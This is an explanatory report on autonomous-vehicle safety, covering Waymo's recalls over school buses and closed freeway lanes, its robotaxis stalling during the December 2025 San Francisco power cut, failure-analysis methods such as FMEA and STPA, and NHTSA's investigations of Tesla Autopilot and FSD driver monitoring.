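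Even if a large majority of the incidents came after the fix, that would not prove that the fix did nothing. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before 17 November 2025, while the period after the fix could be as long as a year. For example, if the cars had illegally passed 20 buses in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the 36 school weeks after it, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds. However, Waymo had reported to NHTSA a remedy for the defect, not just a lower rate. NHTSA now has to find out whether the later cases came from the same defect, from the remote staff, or from something nobody has identified.

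### What a software recall does

Legally, a recall is a manufacturer's notice to NHTSA that its product has a safety defect, with the number of vehicles affected, the history of the problem and the remedy. The cars need not go back to a garage. Waymo finished updating its cars 23 days before it filed the bus recall, and because it owned all of them, it had no customers to notify. It estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, since they had all run the same faulty software.

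Filing a recall puts the defect and the remedy on a public record, whereas a company could send out the same update without telling anyone. NHTSA can later use a recall query to hold the company to that record. In RQ26006, NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed. The answers can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

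### The closed lanes

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had taken steps to help the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

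NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of these events and of the recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the software sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. It first reported the recall on 12 June, before a fix was ready, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026). On 16 June it began installing software that was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June the whole driverless fleet had the update.

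Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. On 6 November the company updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars entered coned-off lanes on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

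California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways effective 11 November, but did not announce the ban until 17 November. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo had by then also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over the closed lanes and the other over junctions where police direct traffic by hand, because cars had failed to stay stopped when an officer signalled them to. Waymo had tested its cars' ability to obey such signals on a closed course in 2024. It corrected the police-signal fault with a software update before it filed, but at the end of November it was still working on the closed-lane fault. Both recalls cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety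 Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents, repeats a press report's figure of 3,871, which dates from June.

The June fix does not seem to have solved the problem. Waymo listed 13 incursions over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The two periods are hard to compare, though, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its fleet had grown by the autumn. Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars encountered in each period.

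### Taking the function away

When engineers cannot quickly improve how a car handles a hazard, they can narrow its operating conditions to avoid that hazard. Waymo did this after a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final remedy.

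| Recall | Vehicles | First response | Software fix | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | Early software update | 5–17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | In development at filing | 6 May 2026 |
| Construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving | 16–29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Update, then withdrawal from freeways | In development at filing | 19 November 2026 |
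| Police signals | 4,488 | Software update | Before filing | 19 November 2026 |

Withdrawing a function is easier to check than a software fix. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the cause of the error, and anyone can see whether it is on the freeway. But passengers lose something useful. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* pointed out that detours would lengthen journeys, which passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles had already found slow before Waymo used the freeways.

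Austin's school district had asked for the same kind of remedy, requesting that Waymo stay off the streets at the beginning and end of the school day. The restriction would have been narrow in hours and place, but it would have covered a busy time for a taxi service. Waymo believed that its November update had already made its cars better than human drivers around buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The car that passed the bus on 12 January did so during the morning pick-up.

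It would have been reasonable for Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses at least until it had good evidence that the fix worked. A temporary restriction would do far less harm than hitting a child, and the company has imposed such restrictions in response to problems with floods and freeways.

### Checking that a fix has worked

Good field monitoring would start by recording every stopped school bus that a car meets and every time the car moves off too early. Waymo is well placed to do this because its cars record their surroundings. When the error rate rises, the company should decide at once whether to restrict the cars while engineers look for the cause. The engineers should also look for other ways the same harm could occur, such as a wrong answer from a remote employee. They can then test the correction on recordings of past encounters and release it to part of the fleet. Waymo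 should keep counting until the new error rate is demonstrably below a limit set in advance, and restore the restriction if it is not.

Waymo did much of this for the buses. It noticed a rising rate, found a cause, validated a correction and installed it in stages. The public record still lacks the final count. In December 2025, NHTSA requested the figures that would supply it in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how many stopped school buses each car had met, which software version was running at each incident, how Waymo first learned of each incident, and how the company monitors whether its cars obey the signals on a bus. A company that does not answer such a request promptly and fully risks fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

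Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters with stopped school buses without an error (3/0.0001, by the rule of three) to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than 1 in 10,000. If one error occurred, it would need about 47,000 encounters in total.

How long this would take depends on how often the cars meet a stopped bus. If each of 3,000 cars met one every school day, the fleet would reach 30,000 encounters in ten school days. If each car met one only every 20 school days, it would take 200, longer than a typical American school year. The target is also not especially strict, since in the busier case an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean about 54 illegal passes in a 180-day school year.

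Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's best public reassurance, which is that its cars have received "no citations since March". This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than an error count, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it or a camera records it, and somebody then issues the ticket. By Waymo's own account, the first known case of the bus fault produced no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

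Each new software version then restarts part of the count, as the bus fault shows. Cars had met school buses for years with the feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles. Those encounters were fair evidence about the old software but poor evidence about the August release, because its new prediction method changed how that feature behaved.

Engineers can still use some of the evidence they collected before an update. If the update leaves the cameras and the bus-recognition software alone, earlier encounters still help to show that the car can see a stop arm. If the update changes how the car decides when to move, those encounters do not show that it will wait. Engineers can partly make up for this loss by replaying old encounters through the new version. This should work better for a stopped bus than for a pedestrian, who might have reacted to the car. But replays cannot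 include situations that no car has recorded, and replaying only the software would not have caught the mistaken answer from Michigan. A company that changes its software every few weeks may never collect 30,000 encounters on one version, so it has to explicitly justify any evidence it carries over.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

In its defence, Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled bus fault, and no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November. It told NHTSA that its cars' sensors and ability to avoid people remained fully functional as they passed buses. It describes its recalls as voluntary and as standard steps in improving its technology. NHTSA did not order them, although it had asked about a bus recall eight days before the Safety Board decided on one. Waymo also cites its wider record, including a claim in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo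 Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

The argument about the sensors has some force, because a Waymo that wrongly passes a bus is probably less dangerous than a driver who does so while looking at a phone. But a car cannot avoid a child it detects too late, and the law makes drivers wait so that a child's safety does not depend on their reactions. In January 2026 NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. That collision did not involve a school bus, but it weakens the case for relying on the sensors as the last defence.

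Waymo's strong overall crash record is weak evidence against the complaint about closed lanes, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the 11 autumn incidents were independent, the lack of injuries would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an injury risk above about 24% per incident. A 10% risk would produce no injuries in 11 independent incidents nearly a third of the time. The three incidents on 9 November may well not have been independent, which would weaken the evidence further.

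Regulators therefore have good reason to act on the error before anyone is injured. NHTSA told Waymo in its information request that breaking school-bus laws may increase the risk of crashes and injuries, and noted that pedestrians had been near the car in Atlanta. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's DMV, went further, Rivers reported, calling Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The workers had already put out cones, and they had not chosen to take part in a trial of driverless cars.

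The ban may also put some passengers in more danger, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on open freeways. Nobody has published the freeway comparison that would settle this, and Waymo is in the best position to produce it. Before the cars can return, the company has to show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. In the meantime, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car who can brake when needed, so that it can continue to count errors.

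## Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at some of these signals to request a remote employee's confirmation that they could cross, and so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind. The cars obstructed traffic largely by operating as their engineers had intended, whereas Waymo could trace the faults behind its recalls by looking at what individual cars had done wrong.

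### What happened that evening

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in San Francisco. The most detailed evidence about the cars comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services. Waymo (2026) submitted one. The city's transport agency submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments.

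Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also sends remote staff a request for confirmation and waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. According to Waymo, the first signals failed at about noon and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

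Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that somebody had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, although Waymo says some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way.

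The city's emergency dispatchers handled over 40% more calls than on an average day and had to ring Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on those hotline calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. Twenty-one minutes after the city first messaged driverless car companies to avoid that area, a dispatcher was still on hold. Stopped Waymos also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes.

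### What is still in dispute

SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but 1,593 is the number of stops, or about two per car. Waymo points out that the total includes some routine halts, such as waiting at a congested merge, so it overstates how often the cars blocked a junction where the traffic lights were out. The city's own count, by SFMTA, was 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. That count is probably too low, because SFMTA staff had more urgent work than reporting stalled cars. SFMTA accepts that nobody can neatly separate the disruption Waymo caused from what the power cut would have caused anyway.

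The outage also hit mobile phone networks, and early coverage such as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suggested the cars might have lost contact with their remote staff. That remains conjecture. In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests and does not mention lost connections.

The backlog cannot explain every blockage. When the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge, a Waymo was in the way and firefighters had to move it. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending the service did not by itself get the cars off the street.

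Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge". Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the commission that its own cars had completed all their rides that day, but this proves little because each had a human driver. The city has a better objection than Tesla's, because although the power cut may have been new to Waymo, the company had known for six months that its hotline could fail when the city needed it. During another emergency, on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

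### One car, then hundreds

Failure impact analysis means working out in advance what follows from each way a system can fail, for whom and how badly. A common method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers take each function in turn, list the ways it can go wrong, and write down the causes, the effects, how severe they are and what could limit them. Here is a short version for the failure mode "car waits for remote confirmation":

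| | One car | Hundreds of cars at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Software is unsure about one dark signal | A power cut darkens signals across the city |
| Immediate effect | Car stands for some seconds | Requests queue, and cars stand for minutes |
| Effect on others | Drivers go round it | Junctions jam; buses and ambulances cannot pass |
| Who can help | A remote employee or a recovery crew | The same people, who are already busy |
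| Warning sign | One slow answer | A steep rise in requests of one kind |
| Severity | Usually minor | Possibly fatal |
| Remedy | Answer the request | Cut the number of requests, keep other cars out, clear the junctions |

An analyst who filled in only the middle column would reasonably conclude that stopping is a safe fallback. Its safety depends on things outside the car, such as room for other drivers to pass, an employee who is free to help and a crew that can retrieve the car. Although one stopped car uses little of these resources, a few hundred can exhaust them.

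The power cut increased the need for help while reducing the help available. The fire department received 58% more calls than its daily average, partly because lifts stop and alarms go off when the electricity fails. Waymo's own facilities lost power, so from about 3 p.m. it was sending cars back to the depot. The signals, phone networks, depots and emergency services all depended in some way on the same electricity supply, so it was unsafe to rely on a plan that assumed any of them would work normally.

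### How the queue builds up

A simple example of a queue shows how quickly this can go wrong. I invented the numbers because Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

Suppose that 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. There are 600 cars in the area without power, and each drives for ten minutes, on average, before it sends a request. At first the cars send 60 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 20 a minute. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the growth slows. The queue stops growing when 200 cars are standing still, because the 400 still moving send 40 requests a minute, which the staff can handle.

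In general, if $N$ cars each drive for $T$ minutes between requests and then wait $W$ minutes for an answer, they send $N/(T+W)$ requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, this equals the number the staff can clear, $\mu$, so

$$W = \frac{N}{\mu} - T.$$

With 600 cars, the wait is $600/40 - 10$, or five minutes.

| Situation | Cars | Staff can clear, per minute | Cars standing | Wait, including the answer |
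|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 600 | 40 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Each answer takes 45 seconds | 600 | 27 | about 330 | 12.5 minutes |
| Twice the cars, same staff | 1,200 | 40 | 800 | 20 minutes |
| Twice the cars, twice the staff | 1,200 | 80 | 400 | 5 minutes |
| Each car sends half as many requests | 600 | 40 | about 15 | about 30 seconds |

Doubling the fleet without hiring more staff quadruples the wait. Staff are also quite likely to answer more slowly in a real emergency, because a junction full of confused drivers takes longer to judge than an empty one.

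There is also a threshold of 400 cars, below which the staff keep up and almost nobody waits. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company had set its confirmation rules during early deployment, and that these had worked in smaller outages. That was true, but a fleet's performance below the threshold is little guide to what will happen above it.

There is also little time to react. In the starting case, 100 cars are stationary within about seven minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began.

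### Looking for the failure of control

FMEA starts from something that fails, and it is a little awkward to say that a car has failed when it stops and waits as designed. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* (Goytia, 2025) reports that Philip Koopman described the episode as a failure of operational management. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better suited to that kind of problem because it treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works. The following sketch shows how its four steps might apply to Waymo's fleet.

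Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The losses are death or injury, including the death of a patient whose ambulance comes late, and the loss of streets and transit that people need. One hazard is a driverless car blocking the road when nobody can promptly move it. Another is a driverless car entering a junction while somebody else is crossing. Waiting for confirmation makes an unsafe crossing less likely but a blocked road more likely, so analysts who considered only one of these hazards would give bad advice.

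Next they draw the control structure, which shows who can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. The software drives the car, and remote employees answer its requests. Managers decide how many employees are on duty and where the cars may go, and they can suspend the service. City dispatchers can ring the hotline or send messages to avoid an area. Somebody should then ask which of these people can see how many cars are waiting. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which suggests its managers did not have one on 20 December.

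In the third step, analysts ask whether each control action could be unsafe if it is missing, comes in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too briefly.

| Control action | Missing | In the wrong situation | Too early or too late | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software holds the car at a junction | Car drives into crossing traffic | Car blocks a fire engine | Car stops only when it is inside the junction | Car stands until the junction jams |
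| Employee confirms that the car may cross | Car stays where it is | Car drives into crossing traffic | Scene has changed since the employee looked | Does not apply to a single answer |
| Managers suspend the service | More cars enter the dark area | Passengers lose their ride for no benefit | Cars have already jammed the junctions | Service resumes while signals are still dark |

The last step is to find causal scenarios, which are the reasons each unsafe action might happen. Managers might suspend the service late because nobody can see the total, because nobody has agreed what total should trigger a suspension, or because the depots have no power and the cars have nowhere to go. An employee might answer late because too few colleagues are on shift. Under pressure to catch up, the same employee might answer wrongly, as one did three weeks later when a Waymo in Austin drove past a school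 bus. The hotline that the city uses to get help with a stuck car might also fail at the same time as the cars, and from the same cause. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its hotline answers too.

Each scenario can be turned into a requirement. For example, a car that has waited a minute without an answer must get clear of the junction by itself, or the company must stop sending cars into an area once 30 of them are waiting there. (The right numbers would have to come from tests.)

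Waymo's main correction was to let staff mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is by far the cheapest remedy for the queue described above, but it means more cars will cross dark junctions without a person checking. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if none of those crossings ended in a collision, the rule of three would rule out only a collision rate above about 1 in 2,300 crossings, and employees had confirmed some of them. The correction is probably right, but Waymo should publish how the cars perform at dark signals without help.

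### Tests that could have found it, and what the rules require

Waymo could have found the threshold without a real power cut by sending remote staff a simulated fleet's requests and doubling the number until waits became unacceptable. It could then have used the result to limit how many cars may enter an area without power. In a loss-of-service drill, its engineers could have cut off remote help to cars on a closed course and checked whether each one got out of the way. A harder drill would have combined a depot out of action, a slow phone network and a dispatcher ringing the hotline when staff were busiest. SFMTA asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to make companies test them with the city in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road.

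Regulators have so far mostly set response times. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from local officials. They must also provide a way to override the car manually, and the DMV can cap the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The rule on calls addresses the 53 minutes on the hotline. But a company can meet it in normal conditions and still not know whether it would do so in a blackout, and the DMV's announcement mentions neither drills nor a limit on simultaneous requests.

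The DMV also wants reports of "vehicle immobilizations". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* links that term to manual intervention, such as a person getting in to drive. The reports may therefore leave out a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on once it receives the answer it was waiting for. Most of Waymo's 1,593 stops ended without anyone fetching the car.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later, Waymos idling in traffic after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In a letter to the state, Mayor Daniel Lurie said that manual overrides had reportedly not worked as designed, and asked for proof that driverless fleets can handle large-scale incidents (ABC7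 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*). The cause was different from December's, but in both cases many cars waiting at once exhausted a resource that one waiting car would not have.

A new state law, SB 1246, goes further in making companies responsible for clearing up. Conklin (2026), arguing for the bill on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, wrote that companies previously had no duty to send anyone to the scene. Senator Dave Cortese's office said in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that the bill would guarantee first responders an on-site contact and require companies to tell cities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and the stronger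 duties on operators begin in 2028. Cities will be able to impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Of the three obstructions the fire department recorded on 20 December, only the 40-minute ambulance delay clearly exceeds 30 minutes.

An early version of the bill would have required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised this ratio for ignoring how often cars need help. The criticism is sound, because in the queue above, one worker for every 30 cars is ample if each car sends a request every 20 minutes but too few if each sends one every ten. A better rule than a fixed ratio would limit waiting time and require the company to show, in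 a simulated blackout, that it can meet the limit.

Waymo has become more willing to suspend service in advance. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo paused all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, after its cars held up traffic on flooded streets earlier that month. The pause began before the next storms arrived and had no end date. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, had warned in July that such suspensions could only be a stopgap, because people such as hospital technicians still have to get to work in an emergency.

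## Tesla's driver assistance and the human as safety check

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars waited for remote employees to answer their requests. A Tesla using driver assistance has its supervisor in the driver's seat, so no queue can form. But the software rarely warns the driver before making a mistake, so the driver usually has to notice the problem unprompted, perhaps after an hour without incident, and take over within seconds.

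### What the driver is for

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Tesla classes both as Level 2 automation, in which the system steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. Waymo's Level 4 cars do not need a supervisor. Tesla's Cybercab does not need one either; it has no steering wheel or pedals and entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

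A safety case for a driverless car has to show that the software can cope with everything in its operating conditions. A Level 2 system can be safe with much worse software, provided that the driver catches its errors. The driver's attention then becomes part of the safety argument and needs evidence like any other part. If the software makes $e$ dangerous errors per mile and the driver fails to correct a fraction $m$ of them, the rate of uncorrected errors is

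$$u = e \times m.$$

Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them. An error then goes uncorrected once every million miles. If Tesla then improves the software so that it errs only every 10,000 miles, but the driver, seeing so few errors, relaxes and misses one in 100, there is still one uncorrected error every million miles.

Drivers seem to relax their supervision as they get used to automation. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 Massachusetts drivers, ten of whom had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, those ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the feature as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the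 wheel as when they drove manually. The sample is small, and these results measure disengagement rather than crashes. But the change over the month suggests that a manufacturer who tests new users for an afternoon will overestimate how well drivers supervise the system.

### How a car checks on its driver

The older way to monitor a driver is with a sensor that measures the slight twisting force a hand puts on the steering wheel. The car issues warnings if the sensor detects no force for a while. The sensor can detect that somebody is touching the wheel, but that person may be reading a phone. It can also miss an attentive driver with a light grip.

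Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on both problems in 2024. Fourteen people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and set off 3,858 attention warnings in more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot. About half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers took about three seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the wheel, which they could do without looking up.

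A camera facing the driver checks attention more directly. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and issues a warning if the driver looks away for too long. Dark glasses, poor light or an awkward seating position can stop the system from working, and it cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about driving. Tesla began using its cabin camera for monitoring in 2021, but many of its older cars lack the camera, which a software update cannot add.

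### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after about a dozen crashes in which Teslas struck stopped emergency vehicles. The agency had found six more such crashes by June 2022, when it widened the inquiry to 830,000 vehicles (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*).

The investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), they set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

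- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had moved the wheel and switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident.

Thirteen of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

The best evidence about attention comes from the first group. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators were able to use video and vehicle logs to work out when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard in 109 crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and for more than ten seconds in 19. A car at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators identified the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked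 less than a second before impact.

These drivers had satisfied Tesla's own monitoring. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use very freely. It also criticised Autosteer for resisting and then switching off when drivers adjusted the wheel, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. In other makes, lane centring paused during the adjustment and then resumed.

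The findings support the conclusion that Tesla was relying on drivers' attention and that its monitoring often failed to secure it, which is enough for a recall. They do not show that Autopilot made crashes more frequent. Investigators studied only crashes, so they could not count the times a driver looked up and braked in time. People without Autopilot also drive into stationary vehicles while looking at their phones. To compare crash rates, NHTSA would have needed records of every crash and the miles driven, but Tesla did not have a record of every crash. Its cars mostly reported crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags go off in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

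### The recall, and whether it worked

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars, saying that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update, as in Waymo's recalls. According to Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, the update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

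NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars and worrying results from the agency's preliminary tests. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This approach is poorly suited to inattentive drivers, since those who most need the stricter setting are probably the least likely to choose it.

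It is hard to conclude much from the 20 crashes alone. In the last year of its earlier review, NHTSA had placed 216 crashes in the three groups, or about 18 a month, so 20 in about four and a half months would be a large fall. But some cars got the update late, crash reports can take months to arrive, and nobody published how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not show whether drivers now look at the road. Reuters (2026) reported that the query was still active in late May 2026, more than two years after it began.

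### When an attentive driver may be too late

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into a different problem, traffic violations committed with FSD engaged, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had driven into a junction against a red light. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since taken action there. Other reports describe cars turning into oncoming lanes or crossing double yellow lines.

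Some of the cars had apparently stopped properly at the red light and then set off, which a driver has little reason to expect. A surprised driver may need two seconds to understand what is happening and brake. In that time, even a car accelerating gently (2 metres per second squared) travels about 13 feet. NHTSA is therefore asking whether drivers had any warning and enough time to intervene; if they did not, even perfect attention monitoring would not have helped.

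The other investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall, and added six more incidents to study.

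Glare and fog can impair both the driver's view and the camera's, so they are a possible common cause of failure. A safety argument that multiplies the camera's error rate by the driver's would underestimate the risk of both failing when glare from the sun impairs both views.

Tesla started improving the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases.

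| NHTSA investigation | Opened | Vehicles | Main evidence | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention | August 2021 | 2,031,220 | 467 relevant crashes, 14 deaths | Closed April 2024, after the recall |
| Whether the recall worked | April 2024 | 2,031,220 | 20 crashes in updated cars | Active in May 2026 |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, 1 death | Upgraded March 2026 |
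| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 58 incidents, 23 injuries | Active in May 2026 |

Tesla's own field monitoring has made these investigations harder. When NHTSA requested records of traffic violations, Tesla replied that keyword searches had returned many irrelevant items and that 8,313 records still needed manual review, according to an extension notice (NHTSA, 2026). In the visibility inquiry, Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit into crash reports that Tesla had filed late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

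### How a jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), the jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

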